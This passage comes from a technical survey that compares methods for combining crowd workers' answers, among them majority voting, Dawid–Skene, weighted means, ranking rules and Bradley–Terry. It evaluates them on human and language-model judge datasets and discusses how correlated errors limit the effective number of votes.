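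Relevance was the hardest case for methods with one number per worker. ZenCrowd and CATD fell well below majority voting, and both got worse once items had four or more answers. Zheng and colleagues suspect that low-quality workers were the cause. The initial majority vote is wrong on nearly half of these items, so a method that rates workers against it can easily give the wrong workers more weight, and more data then reinforces the mistake. PM also has one number per worker but scored 59.0%, so the number of parameters can't be the whole explanation.

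On the tweets, accuracy rose by about 20 percentage points as the number of answers per tweet went from one to ten, and hardly at all after that. Workers were right 79% of the time. If their errors had been independent, a majority of 20 would have been right on more than 99% of tweets, but it was right on 93.3%. The remaining 67 mistakes are on tweets that most workers misread, so more votes from similar workers won't correct them. Dawid and Skene's method still corrected 27 of them, probably by discounting answers that workers gave too readily.

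Zheng and colleagues recommend majority voting to anyone who has more than about 20 answers per item and wants a simple method, and Dawid and Skene's method to anyone who wants very good results with little computation. On the tweets, majority voting made 27 more mistakes per thousand items than Dawid and Skene's method, which took only 0.8 seconds. GLAD, which models item difficulty, ran for 98 minutes on the relevance data and scored slightly below majority voting.

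The datasets differ in redundancy, number of options, worker skill and answers per worker, so four datasets are too few to isolate the effect of any one factor. They average 112 to 235 answers per worker, but many workers gave only a few, which is too little data to estimate a confusion matrix.

None of these explanations fits the website ratings. All ten methods scored between 35.3% and 36.5%, a difference of about 18 websites. Yet the average worker was right 65% of the time. If such workers erred independently and spread their wrong answers evenly, the most common of eight answers would be right about 94% of the time. The workers also agreed with one another about as much as they did on the product pairs. Either most of them shared an idea of "adult" that differs from the experts', or a few bad workers gave most of the answers, or something is wrong with the gold labels. Zheng and colleagues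 don't explain the discrepancy, so this dataset provides little evidence about the merits of weighting.

### What known answers added

Zheng and colleagues also tested whether gold questions improve the methods. They used each worker's score on a qualification test as the worker's initial rating, which seven of the methods for yes/no and multiple-choice items can use. The workers who answered questions about tweets took a real test of 20 items, which changed the methods' accuracies by at most 0.1 percentage points. The 20 answers per tweet were already enough for the methods to identify the reliable workers.

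For the other datasets, they simulated the test. On the product pairs, which had only three answers each, the changes in accuracy ranged from −0.02 to +1.35 points. The only large change was on relevance, where ZenCrowd's accuracy rose by 7 points to 55.2%. The model and the answers had not changed, so its original 48.2% came from a bad starting point. CATD's accuracy fell by more than a point, so a better start doesn't help every method. Some of the smaller figures are doubtful. For example, GLAD's accuracy on the websites is listed as a gain of 0.43 points, but the new score is lower than the one in the main results.

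A qualification test affects only the first round of an iterative method, which then re-estimates the workers' ratings from their answers. Hidden gold questions have a more lasting effect because the method can keep their answers fixed in every round. Zheng and colleagues gave the methods up to half of the true answers and repeated the test 100 times for each share. Accuracy on the remaining items generally rose with the share, though very little on the tweets. ZenCrowd and CATD, which had done worst on relevance, were the most sensitive to the share.

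To reveal the true answers to even 10% of the product pairs, the organiser must know about 830 of them and pay workers for about 2,500 answers to the same pairs. Zheng and colleagues didn't test whether spending that money on extra answers to the other pairs would help more.

### What a benchmark without an oracle leaves open

Zheng and colleagues compare the methods with majority voting and with one another, but not with oracle weighting. Their results therefore give only a lower bound on how much knowing the workers' reliability could improve on majority voting. On relevance, for example, Raykar and colleagues' method beat majority voting by 7.4 points, but the results don't show how much better the best possible rule would do.

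The same gap makes failures ambiguous. If ten methods tie, as they nearly do on the websites, the workers may be equally good, or all the methods may have missed real differences among them. Six methods reached exactly 96.0% on the tweets, which could mean that they used all the information in the answers or that they all missed the same information. A researcher can't tell from these scores whether to design a better estimator or collect better answers.

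Every product pair and tweet has a gold label, and the average worker has 142 graded answers on the product pairs and 235 on the tweets. One could therefore approximate the oracle without leaking test answers by counting each worker's errors on half of the items and using those counts to weight the worker's answers on the other half. This would be much harder for the other two datasets, where each worker's confusion matrix has twelve free parameters. If the items with gold labels have the usual number of answers, the average worker has about 28 graded answers in the relevance dataset and about 15 in the website dataset.

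### Small panels with an oracle

Meir and colleagues do include an oracle in their tests on people. In the earlier version of their study, panels of workers answered 15 yes/no items, and the score shows how far each method moves from majority voting towards the oracle. GoldenGate is a set of images to sort into two categories. In the Predict datasets, four groups of people, with different payment rules and feedback, forecast whether certain events would happen. BinaryDots, which Meir and colleagues collected, asks about the number of dots in images. The shares of the oracle gap are:

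| Dataset | Workers | Dawid–Skene | Spectral method | Iterative average proximity | Belief propagation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GoldenGate | 15 | 79% | 37% | 77% | 67% |
| Predict, group 1 | 30 | 7% | 7% | 12% | −10% |
| Predict, group 2 | 30 | 2% | 9% | 6% | −9% |
| Predict, group 3 | 30 | 7% | 13% | 11% | −2% |
| Predict, group 4 | 30 | 11% | 31% | 19% | 3% |
| BinaryDots | 30 | −6% | −3% | 0% | −62% |

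On GoldenGate, the best methods get most of the oracle's advantage over majority voting with only 15 answers per worker. With 30 workers, almost every method labels every image correctly. On the forecasts, most methods get less than a fifth of the oracle's advantage, and on the dots none of the four methods improves on majority voting.

The low figures look worse than they are, because this oracle uses the workers' actual errors on the test items, which no estimator can legitimately do. A share near zero on the dots could mean that the workers hardly differ in skill, or that they differ and the methods fail to detect it. An oracle with reliabilities measured on other items would distinguish the two cases.

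The 2023 version of the study has more human datasets, with ten workers and 15 items per panel, but its score doesn't refer to the oracle. Flags and Dogs are images with four and ten possible labels, and six further sets carry the names of their subjects. The table converts the scores into approximate reductions in mistakes relative to majority voting:

| Dataset | CRH | TOP2 | Iterative average proximity |
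|---|---|---|---|
| Flags | 29% | 47% | 46% |
| Pokémon | 20% | 43% | 43% |
| GoldenGate | 15% | 33% | 31% |
| Medicine | 6% | 28% | 21% |
| IT | 6% | 10% | 13% |
| Chinese | 4% | 6% | 10% |
| Dogs | 2% | 0% | 8% |
| Science | 2% | −2% | 6% |
| English | 2% | 2% | 2% |
| Predict (range over four groups) | 0% to 2% | −2% to 2% | 2% to 6% |

Weighting nearly halves the mistakes on some subjects and makes almost no difference on others. The large gains are on subjects such as flags and Pokémon, where a few people probably know most of the answers and the rest guess. TOP2 does well with such a crowd, which resembles the hammer-spammer population, but among forecasters it is no better than majority voting.

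Meir and colleagues ran Dawid and Skene's method only on GoldenGate and the forecasts. It made about 32% fewer mistakes than majority voting on GoldenGate and 0% to 4% fewer on the forecasts. Belief propagation made about 26% fewer on GoldenGate but 15% to 22% more on the forecasts. Iterative average proximity, Meir and colleagues' own method, is the only one in the table that improved on majority voting every time, though they note that specialised methods sometimes overtake it as the panels grow.

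### Nineteen datasets and the case for majority voting

Li, Rubinstein and Cohn (2019), in *Truth Inference at Scale*, argue that researchers had been testing their estimators under the wrong conditions. Estimators look good when items have three answers or fewer, or when many workers are careless. In practice, organisers usually collect at least five answers per item, and platforms let them screen the workers. Li and colleagues say that most models do worse than majority voting under those conditions.

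The tests used 19 human datasets, 16 of which have more than five answers per item. The largest has 569,282 judgements of the mood of tweets about the weather. In the smallest, workers judged whether each of 108 photographs contains a duck. The tests covered the ten multiple-choice methods that Zheng and colleagues had released, plus a new one.

The results table doesn't fully support the claim. Seven of the nine existing weighted methods have a higher mean accuracy than majority voting (82.0%), and only Minimax (81.4%) and CRH (80.5%) are lower. The gains are small, however. The best existing method, a Bayesian version of Dawid and Skene's, averages 83.5%, which is about 9% fewer mistakes than majority voting.

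The gains are also uneven. To test whether they could be due to chance, Li and colleagues ranked the datasets by how much each method differed from majority voting, then added up the ranks of the datasets on which the method did worse. For a method no better than majority voting, this sum should be about half of the total of 190. The sum for Dawid and Skene's method was 71, and a sum that low would occur by chance about one time in six. GLAD's sum was 47, the only result among the nine methods that is significant at the 5% level. Its mean accuracy is slightly lower than that of Dawid and Skene's method, so its gains must be smaller but more consistent. With nine methods tested, one significant result could be due to chance.

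The 19 datasets are not independent evidence either. Three of them have the same items, and one of those three is the other two combined. Two more pairs differ only in who answered. Li and colleagues had to weight all the datasets equally in the mean accuracy, so one photograph in the duck dataset counts as much as 77 product pairs.

Confusion matrices did well on the duck, facial expression and document relevance datasets, where workers' accuracy varied greatly with the true answer. They did less well on the weather tweets, music genres and factual claims. The number of answers each worker gives for each option matters more than the worker's total. The music workers gave 67 answers each, but a matrix for ten genres has 90 numbers to estimate. The workers who checked factual claims gave 3,771 answers each on average, but some answer options were too rare to learn how workers treat them.

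The new method, Bayesian Weighted Average, goes back to one number per worker. It treats yes and no as 1 and 0, takes a weighted mean for each item, and weights each worker by

weight = (a + N) ÷ (b + S)

Here N is the number of items the worker has answered, S is the sum of the squared differences between the worker's answers and the current means, and a and b act as imaginary earlier answers and mistakes. With a = 15 and b = 3, a new worker starts with a weight of 5. One answer that matches the current mean exactly raises this only to 5.3, whereas PM would give such a worker the highest weight. A worker with 200 answers and an S of 10 gets 16.5. For multiple-choice items, the method scores each option as a separate yes/no question and chooses the one with the highest score.

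Bayesian Weighted Average had a mean accuracy of 83.5% and lost 39 of 171 possible ranks to majority voting, a significant difference at the 2.5% level. Li and colleagues chose the value of a after plotting mean accuracy on the same 19 datasets, so the test labels influenced the choice, although the curve is nearly flat around the chosen values. The method can't reverse the answers of a worker who is usually wrong. Li and colleagues accept this because such workers are rare on screened platforms.

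### Two confusion matrices for everybody

Chen, Feng and Zhang (2025), in *Understanding the Essence*, repeat the comparison on 11 datasets with three or more options, eight of which Li and colleagues also used. The mean accuracies of the methods the two works share are:

| Method | 19 datasets (Li and colleagues) | 11 multiple-choice datasets (Chen and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|
| Majority voting | 82.0% | 69.9% |
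| Dawid–Skene | 83.1% | 70.5% |
| Bayesian Dawid–Skene | 83.5% | 69.3% |
| The same, with groups of similar workers | 82.9% | 68.0% |
| GLAD | 83.1% | 71.0% |
| CATD | 83.3% | 70.2% |
| Bayesian Weighted Average | 83.5% | 71.3% |

The Bayesian version of Dawid and Skene's method falls from joint first to below majority voting, so whether a method seems worth using can depend on the choice of datasets. None of the weighted methods in the right-hand column differs significantly from majority voting.

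Chen and colleagues blame the number of parameters and illustrate the problem with Val5, a dataset of 100 texts in five mood categories, with 1,000 answers from 38 workers. The usual models fit a confusion matrix with 20 free parameters for each worker, so they estimate 760 parameters from 1,000 answers. Majority voting gets 35.2% of Val5 right and Bayesian Dawid–Skene gets 33%, but plain Dawid–Skene does better, at 41%.

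Their remedy is to learn just two confusion matrices, or prototypes, for the whole crowd. One starts out as a fairly accurate worker, the other as someone slightly worse than a guesser. For each answer, a worker follows one of the two prototypes, with a probability specific to that worker. On Val5, the model has 78 parameters, 40 for the prototypes and one for each worker.

This is a simpler account of a worker than a single confusion matrix, although Chen and colleagues describe it as richer. The model picks a prototype afresh for each answer, so a worker who follows the first prototype 70% of the time behaves exactly like one with a single matrix made of 70% of the first and 30% of the second. Every worker's matrix therefore lies on the line between the two prototypes. This restriction probably helps the method, because everyone's answers help to estimate the same two matrices.

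The prototype model averaged 74.7%, against 71.8% for the next best method, and its advantage over majority voting is significant at the 1% level. Chen and colleagues report an improvement of 15% on Val5. If this means percentage points, that 100-item dataset alone accounts for nearly half of the three-point lead. They also report the settings that had the highest mean accuracy on the test datasets. This choice doesn't explain the whole lead, since every other setting they tried also beat the next best method, scoring between 72.1% and 74.7%. The model scored slightly below the average of all the methods on images of dogs, where the workers were good and gave many answers.

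### Comparisons and practice in 2026

In Singer and colleagues' comparison on 27 datasets, described in the previous section, Dawid and Skene's method clearly beat majority voting on yes/no items where redundancy was high and matched it where redundancy was low. The 2017 tweets, with 20 answers each, fit the same pattern. The comparison is evidence against the argument that redundancy makes weights unnecessary. When redundancy is high, majority voting's remaining mistakes are ones that extra votes can't fix, and an estimator has better evidence about each worker. Majority voting is safest when answers are few and spread over many workers.

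Many organisers still use majority voting without trying other methods. *Wisdom of the AI Crowd (AI-CROWD) for Ground Truth Approximation* had eleven language models label 1,000 texts from each of four benchmarks and merged the labels with the majority-vote function of crowd-kit, a Python library for combining crowd answers. To support this choice, it cites studies in which majority voting beat Dawid–Skene and GLAD for groups of 10 to 20 good annotators, but it doesn't run either method on its own data.

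Its results include each model's accuracy, which allows a partial check. On news topics, majority voting was right on 87.4% of the texts and the best single model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, on 91.3%. Choosing the best of eleven models after the fact overstates its accuracy a little, but not enough to explain the whole gap. Someone who knew the models' reliabilities could have beaten majority voting by nearly four percentage points just by following one model.

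An estimator that relied on agreement would probably not have picked out Gemini 2.5 Flash, which agreed with the majority on 93.6% of the news texts and ranked tenth of the eleven models on agreement. Grok 4.1 Fast agreed most often, on 97.4%, but was right on only 86.2%, so weighting by agreement would have favoured it over Gemini, which was five points more accurate.

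## Tests on human estimates and rankings

In the simulations, fifteen numerical answers per worker were often enough for a weighted mean to close most of the gap between the plain mean and the oracle-weighted mean. With human estimates, weighting reduced the error on drawings of triangles and photographs of buildings, but no method beat the plain mean on a well-known set of emotion scores. With rankings, the gains depended as much on the voting rule as on the weights.

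### Turning past errors into weights

Four common methods for numbers work in rounds. Each round estimates the true values by a weighted mean, then rates the workers by how far their answers are from those estimates. Let N be the number of items a worker has answered and S the sum of the worker's squared distances from the current estimates. The weights are then:

| Method | Weight |
|---|---|
| Gaussian model with worker variances (Raykar and colleagues) | N ÷ S |
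| CATD | χ²(N) ÷ S |
| GTM, the Gaussian Truth Model | roughly (N + a) ÷ (S + b) |
| CRH, which uses the same rule as PM | −ln(S ÷ the largest S of any worker) |

The Gaussian model estimates a worker's error variance as S ÷ N and uses this estimate in the oracle's inverse-variance formula. A short lucky streak can therefore give a worker too much weight. If one worker has answered two items, both within a point of the estimate, and another has answered 200 items with a typical error of 20, the model gives the first worker at least 400 times as much weight.

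CATD reduces that advantage by using the upper end of a 95% confidence interval for each worker's variance. The factor χ²(N), a percentile of the chi-squared distribution, is 0.05 for two answers, 3.2 for ten and 163 for 200. The newcomer's weight is now about 12 times the experienced worker's, which is still a lot for someone with two answers.

GTM adds priors. The constants a and b act like imaginary earlier answers and errors, and a prior on the true values pulls each estimate slightly towards a typical value.

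Like PM, CRH gives the worst worker a weight of zero, which can be too harsh. If three workers have variances of 1, 4 and 4, their weights are 1.39, 0 and 0. The estimate then uses only the best worker's answers and has a variance of 1.0, the same as the plain mean. Dividing by the sum of the S values instead of the largest would give weights of 2.20, 0.81 and 0.81 and a variance of 0.69, close to the oracle's 0.67.

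### Emotion scores: the plain mean wins

The fifth dataset in the 2017 benchmark by Zheng and colleagues has 700 items. Each asks how strongly a text expresses an emotion such as anger, on a scale from −100 to 100. Thirty-eight workers gave 7,000 answers, ten per item. The errors were:

| Method | Mean absolute error | Root mean square error |
|---|---|---|
| Plain mean | 12.02 | 17.84 |
| Gaussian model with worker variances | 12.20 | 18.97 |
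| Median | 13.53 | 21.26 |
| PM | 13.91 | 21.96 |
| CATD | 16.36 | 25.94 |

The Gaussian model's squared error is 13% higher than the plain mean's, PM's is 51% higher and CATD's is more than twice as high. Zheng and colleagues conclude that the methods probably didn't estimate the workers' quality accurately.

The workers differed in quality, with root mean square errors from 20 to 45 and an average of 28.9. If their errors had been independent and averaged zero, the mean of ten answers would have had an error of about 9. Its actual error was almost twice that, so the workers must have tended to miss in the same direction.

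A rough calculation shows that better weights could improve only slightly on the plain mean. It assumes that each worker's error on an item is the sum of a part that all workers share and an individual part. A typical worker's squared error is about 835 (28.9²), and the squared error of the mean of ten workers is 318 (17.84²). Averaging ten workers divides only the individual part of the squared error by ten, so the individual part must be about 574 and the shared part about 261. Individual errors therefore account for only 57 of the mean's 318. If perfect weights halved those 57, the root mean square error would fall from 17.8 to 17.0.

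Poor weights can reduce accuracy by more than that. By the same calculation, with ten answers per item, PM is about as accurate as the plain mean of 2.6 typical workers' answers, and CATD is about as accurate as the mean of 1.4.

The median's poor result suggests another problem. If six workers see no anger in a text and answer 0, while four answer 40, the median is 0 and the mean is 16. When the gold score is an average of several judges' scores, the mean is likely to be closer to it. A method that favours workers near the consensus may then give most weight to the six who answered 0 and lose the information in the other answers. Some of the shared error may also come from the gold scores, since the anger in a text has no exact value.

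Better information did little to help the iterative methods. When Zheng and colleagues set the workers' starting ratings from simulated qualification tests, PM's mean absolute error rose from 13.91 to 17.27 and CATD's from 16.36 to 17.97, while the Gaussian model's stayed at 12.20. Revealing some of the true scores and keeping them fixed in every round lowered the errors only slightly.

### Triangles and buildings: weighting helps

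The 2023 study by Meir and colleagues includes the same emotion scores along with two other kinds of estimate. In the triangle experiments, people saw two corners of a triangle with their angles and marked where the third corner should be. For the building data, Mechanical Turk workers judged the heights of buildings in photographs by moving a slider. Each test used ten workers and 15 items. Converted into approximate changes in squared error relative to the plain mean, the results were:

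| Dataset | CRH | CATD | GTM | TOP2 | Iterative average proximity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Triangles, first set | −32% | −13% | −25% | −6% | −33% |
| Triangles, second set | −17% | −11% | −10% | −21% | −20% |
| Building heights | −17% | +11% | −17% | +27% | −20% |
| Emotion scores | +2% | +44% | +2% | +56% | +4% |

CRH, GTM and iterative average proximity had lower error than the plain mean on the three upper datasets and slightly higher error on emotions. No method beat the plain mean on emotions, though the simplest version of average proximity tied it.

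Even where weighting helped on human data, it helped much less than in simulations. In the earlier version of the study, Meir and colleagues report that the cautious version of average proximity closed 17% to 38% of the oracle gap on triangles and buildings, compared with 74% to 86% on artificial Gaussian data. That oracle again benefits from leaked answers, so the true shares are probably somewhat higher.

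Switching to absolute distances turned some gains into losses. In simulations with absolute distances and a weighted median, scoring workers by their distance from the median did best. On human answers from ten workers, it did worse than the plain median, by 41% of the oracle gap on the first triangle set, 15% on the second and 11% on buildings. Average proximity was much weaker in the same simulations, but on the human answers it ranged from no change to a 5% gain, so choosing between the two methods by simulation would have led to the wrong choice for ten workers.

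### Why the datasets differ

Weights are useless on emotions even though the workers differed in accuracy. The worst had about five times the squared error of the best.

Noisy variance estimates are a more plausible explanation, since fifteen answers per worker are few, but they don't explain why weighting helped on some datasets and hurt on others. The triangle and building tests also used fifteen answers per worker, and weighting helped there. In the benchmark, the emotion workers averaged 184 answers each, so the standard error of a typical worker's estimated variance would be only about 10%, yet weighting still hurt. Noise can account for some of CATD's and PM's mistakes on workers who gave few answers.

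Shared error fits the emotion results best, because weights can't remove it and it makes the most accurate workers look unreliable.

The scale of the questions may matter as well. The true building heights have a variance of 51,567, or a standard deviation of 227 in the units of the data, so a worker who moves the slider without looking can be off by hundreds. Errors that large distort the plain mean and are easy to detect. Careless emotion scores do less harm, as even the worst worker's typical error was 45. Neither set of experiments tests these explanations directly. An approximate oracle, built with the split-half method suggested for the product pairs, would show whether good weights can beat the plain mean on emotions.

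### Pulling the estimates together

The adjustment in *Empirical Bayes approach to Truth Discovery problems*, which pulls finished estimates towards their average, can follow any of these methods. Let M be the average estimate over all m items and v the error variance of the estimates. Then

new estimate = M + (1 − B) × (old estimate − M)

B = (m − 3) × v ÷ ∑ (old estimate − M)²

B is close to 1 when the estimates vary only slightly more than their errors alone would cause, and close to 0 when they vary much more.

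The work gives an example with four workers and four items whose true values are 10, 9, 12 and 16. The plain mean has an average squared error of 9.41, and the oracle-weighted mean has 8.22. The formula gives B = 0.24, so it moves each oracle-weighted estimate about a quarter of the way toward the average of the four estimates, which reduces the error to 6.68.

The adjustment lowers the expected total squared error whatever the true values are, provided that the errors are independent and Gaussian, the variances are known and there are more than three items. The inverse-variance oracle is therefore the best unbiased weighted mean but not the best possible rule. The guarantee covers only the total, so an item with an unusually high or low true value may get a worse estimate.

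In practice, the variance v is unknown. If the organiser guesses a fixed value, the adjustment still helps as long as the guess is less than twice the true variance. A guess that is too large pulls the estimates too far.

On human data, the adjustment reduced the error on emotion scores, where weighting had failed, because it does not depend on differences between workers. It did so for a range of starting methods, especially when few workers answered. It failed to reduce the error on triangles and buildings. If the estimates of building heights had an error variance of 500, for example, the best possible adjustment would reduce the error by only 1%.

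The adjustment did work on buildings when the experimenters selected a subset of similar heights, which cut the variance of the true values from 51,567 to 633. With the same error variance of 500, the possible reduction rises to 44%. But they selected the subset using the true answers. An organiser without those would have to group the items by their estimated values or by something visible in advance, such as whether a photograph shows a house or a skyscraper.

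### Rankings need both a rule and weights

Combining rankings requires both a voting rule and a set of weights. The Borda, Copeland, Kemeny and plurality rules all have weighted versions, in which a worker with a weight of 2 counts as two voters.

Weights can't restore information that the voting rule ignores. In the earlier example with five simulated workers and the true order a, b, c, d, e, three workers put a first and two put b first. Plurality counts only first places, so c, d and e all score zero whatever the weights are, and a random draw decides their order. Borda's rule uses every place, and with it the oracle weights correctly moved c above d.

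Mao, Procaccia and Chen studied rankings from Mechanical Turk in two papers. *Social Choice for Human Computation* found that more intricate voting rules significantly outperformed basic ones. The later *Better Human Computation Through Principled Voting* concluded that human voting errors can differ from what popular theoretical models predict. The Mallows simulations draw their rankings from such a model, so their results may not hold for human rankings.

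### Dots and puzzles

Mao and colleagues' rankings have become a standard test because the correct order is known exactly. In one task, workers rank four pictures by the number of dots. According to *Mechanical Turk Dots (00024)* in PrefLib, a public library of preference data, the pictures contain 200, 200 + i, 200 + 2i and 200 + 3i dots, where i is 3, 5, 7 or 9 depending on the level. At i = 3, neighbouring pictures differ by only 1.5%. Each level has 40 sets of pictures, and 20 people ranked each set. In the other task, workers rank four scrambled 8-puzzles (sliding-tile boards) by how few moves each is from the solution, again at four levels, labelled 5, 7, 9 and 11.

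Meir and colleagues drew ten workers at a time and compared weighted rules with the same rules unweighted. Under Borda's rule, the approximate changes in the number of reversed pairs were:

| Task and level | TOP2 | Multidimensional annotation scaling | Average proximity | Iterative average proximity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dots, 3 | +15% | +4% | −2% | +2% |
| Dots, 5 | +20% | +8% | −2% | −2% |
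| Dots, 7 | +30% | +11% | −6% | −4% |
| Dots, 9 | +15% | −2% | −11% | −18% |
| Puzzles, 5 | +2% | +17% | −4% | −4% |
| Puzzles, 7 | −13% | −31% | −26% | −33% |
| Puzzles, 9 | +185% | +33% | −10% | −2% |
| Puzzles, 11 | +13% | +6% | −6% | −6% |

Average proximity improves on the unweighted rule at every level, though usually by less than 12%. Its gains on the dot pictures grow as the pictures become easier to tell apart, which makes sense because when nobody can see a difference of three dots, all the workers are close to guessing and there are no experts to find.

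The small gains are unsurprising because the method rates each worker from a single ranking of four pictures, which amounts to six yes/no answers. It can therefore give less weight to a ranking that is unusual compared with the other nine, but it can't account for a worker's record over many items.

TOP2 made the results worse at seven of the eight levels. It relies on a core of similar workers, which is hard to identify here because four pictures have only 24 possible orders. If ten people ranked the pictures at random, there would be an 89% chance that at least two gave identical rankings. On the hard sets, the core TOP2 finds may be two people who agree by chance.

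The worst result, +185%, corresponds to a published score of +48%. That score is an average, and easy samples can dominate it. If Borda's rule usually ranked the items at this level correctly, a few extra reversed pairs could account for the whole figure. Even so, TOP2's score at puzzle level 7 was an improvement, and all the methods' scores jump between neighbouring levels. Choosing a method based on its result on one of these datasets would be unwise.

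The effect of the weights also depends on the voting rule. Under Copeland's rule, weighting by average proximity reversed about 32% fewer pairs than the unweighted rule on the puzzles numbered as easiest (level 5), compared with 4% under Borda. On rankings that Meir and colleagues derived from the building heights, the same answers gave a gain of about 43% under Copeland, 11% under plurality and none under Borda. On the hardest dots, there was no gain even under Copeland. As in the simulations, the weights probably help Copeland's rule mainly by breaking ties.

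Meir and colleagues found that weights improved simple rules the most and Kemeny's rule only slightly. In the earlier version of the study, they also found that copying the ranking of the worker with the highest proximity weight beat the unweighted Kemeny rule. That worker's ranking has the smallest total distance from all the others. Kemeny's rule also picks the ranking with the smallest total distance, but it can pick one that nobody submitted, so copying the top worker is a restricted form of Kemeny's rule. Copying probably did better because the Kemeny rule in these experiments ignores the size of the majority for each pair.

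### Comparing two things at a time

Ranking a long list is tiring, so organisers often show workers two alternatives and ask which is better. The Bradley–Terry model gives each alternative a score s and assumes that a preferred over b has the probability

p = exp(s_a) ÷ (exp(s_a) + exp(s_b))

p is 50% if the scores are equal and 88% if they differ by 2. The scores always form a consistent order, even when the workers' answers contradict one another.

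This basic model treats all workers alike. Crowd-BT, which Xi Chen, Paul Bennett and colleagues introduced in 2013, adds a reliability η for each worker:

P(worker prefers a over b) = η × p + (1 − η) × (1 − p)

A worker with η = 1 follows the model, one with η = 0.5 answers at random, and one with η = 0 reverses every preference. The method chooses the scores and reliabilities that make the collected answers most probable. As in the Dawid–Skene model, reversing every score and reliability gives a false solution that fits equally well, so the method must assume that most workers are trying to answer correctly.

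The closeness of the alternatives limits what reliability can add. Take three workers with η = 0.9, 0.6 and 0.6:

| Probability p for the better alternative | Majority vote picks it | Oracle weighting picks it |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 79.2% | 90.0% |
| 90% | 73.6% | 82.0% |
| 60% | 56.0% | 58.0% |

Identifying the good worker helps a lot when the alternatives are easy to tell apart. When they are nearly equal, even the best worker's answer is close to random, and the oracle gains only two percentage points. Many more comparisons would then be more useful than a few good workers.

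Crowd-BT also assumes that an unreliable worker often errs even on obvious comparisons. Other models multiply the difference in scores by a factor for each worker, so that poor workers err mainly on close comparisons. If two scores differ by 4, a Crowd-BT worker with η = 0.7 picks the better alternative 69% of the time, while a worker who halves the difference in scores picks it 88% of the time. If the scores differ by only 0.4, the figures are 54% and 55%. Close comparisons can barely distinguish the two kinds of worker, so an organiser who wants to know which model fits needs to include some easy ones.

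Like the Mallows tests, simulations of either model favour the estimator that assumes that model. Human comparisons of items with a known order, such as pairs of dot pictures, avoid this bias but provide little evidence about matters of taste.

The distinction is important for language models, because developers commonly train them on people's choices between two replies and fit the Bradley–Terry model to those choices. Often only one person judges each pair, so majority voting is impossible. If a single scoring model covers all the replies, researchers can still estimate each person's reliability from how often that person agrees with its predictions. But a person who prefers short answers in a crowd that prefers long ones would look unreliable. Disagreeing with the crowd about dots is at least sometimes a factual mistake, but giving less weight to someone with different preferences may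 remove a legitimate minority opinion, and no gold label can show whether it does.

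## When workers make the same mistakes

The oracle's log-odds weights are the best possible only if workers' errors are independent given the true answer. Suppose three workers are each right 70% of the time on yes/no items, and two of them copy the third. A fourth worker answers alone and is right 80% of the time. The log-odds weights give the three identical answers a combined 2.54 against 1.39 for the fourth worker, so the oracle always follows the copied answer and is right 70% of the time, no better than majority voting. If the copied answer counted once, it would weigh 0.85, the fourth worker would decide, and accuracy would be 80%. Counting the copies as independent also inflates confidence. When all four workers agree, the weights give a 98% chance that they are right, but the true chance is 90%.

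Estimators that infer reliability from agreement also make copiers look more reliable than workers who answer alone, as in the earlier copying examples. The best rule for dependent workers must account for which mistakes occur together as well as how often each worker errs. For numerical answers, it uses the correlation between errors, and the resulting weights can be negative. If two unbiased workers have error variances of 1 and 4 and an error correlation of 0.8, the best weights are 1.33 and −0.33. The worse worker's answer is useful only as a clue to the error in the better one's. Small mistakes in an estimated correlation can change such weights a great deal.

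### Hard items and shared misconceptions

Workers' errors can be correlated even when no one copies anyone else. In the earlier example, five workers were each right on 95% of easy items and 55% of hard ones. Across all items, the errors of any two workers have a correlation of 0.21. Within the easy items or within the hard items, the correlation is zero, so difficulty explains all the dependence. Adding workers still helps, though slowly.

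Dependence beyond difficulty is the correlation between workers' errors that remains among equally hard items. Language models that learned the same false claim will repeat it on an otherwise easy question, and adding more such models strengthens the wrong majority. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that when models answered a question wrongly, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%.

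The same work reports that at least one model was right on 98.4% of questions and attributes the difference from 84.3% to correlated errors. This overstates their effect, because on four-option questions at least one of 15 random guessers would be right 98.7% of the time, and nobody could tell which one.

### The effective number of votes

A formula from survey statistics condenses dependence into one number:

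effective votes = k ÷ (1 + (k − 1) × φ)

Each worker's record is written as a list of 0s (right) and 1s (wrong), and φ is the average correlation between two workers' lists. If k workers' errors are independent and each has variance v, their average has variance v/k. If instead the average correlation is φ, the variance is 1 + (k − 1)φ times as large. The average of the k workers' errors then varies as much as the average for k/(1 + (k − 1)φ) independent workers.

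For nine judges with φ = 0.391, the denominator is 1 + 8 × 0.391 = 4.13, so they provide 9 ÷ 4.13 = 2.18 effective votes. Five such judges provide 1.95 effective votes and a hundred provide 2.52. The total stays below 1/0.391, or 2.56, however many judges are added.

An organiser without gold labels can't calculate φ, because it depends on knowing which answers are wrong. The formula also describes the average of the votes, not the accuracy of the winning answer. *Blind to the Pivotal Vote* (2026) argues that such an average misses value concentrated in a few items. A judge who mostly repeats the others may still be useful if they disagree on items split five to four, where one vote changes the result.

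### Nine language models and a simulated independent panel

The figure of 2.18 comes from *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026), which tested nine language models from seven families on 1,000 items from each of four datasets. In MNLI and SNLI, each model decides whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. In AlphaNLI, it picks the better of two hypotheses, and in RewardBench the better of two replies. Each item in the first three datasets has labels from 100 people, and the most common label serves as the truth.

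Kohli then simulated a panel of independent judges with the same individual error patterns:

1. Sort the items into three difficulty levels by how much the 100 people disagreed.
2. For each judge and each level, count the judge's answers against the gold labels to get a confusion matrix.
3. For each item, draw nine votes from these matrices, independently of one another, and take the majority. Repeat 10,000 times.

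The accuracies, in per cent, were:

| | MNLI | SNLI | AlphaNLI | RewardBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority voting | 72.0 | 77.7 | 88.7 | 92.7 |
| Dawid–Skene | 70.7 | 77.6 | 89.5 | 92.7 |
| Weights from accuracy on gold labels | 72.2 | 77.7 | 88.7 | 92.7 |
| Weights from error correlations on gold labels | 72.4 | 78.4 | 86.2 | 94.1 |
| Best single judge | 71.8 | 84.2 | 91.2 | 95.5 |
| Simulated independent panel, majority voting | 94.0 | 91.7 | 96.3 | 99.5 |
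| *Effective votes of the real panel* | 2.18 | 2.35 | 2.48 | 1.99 |

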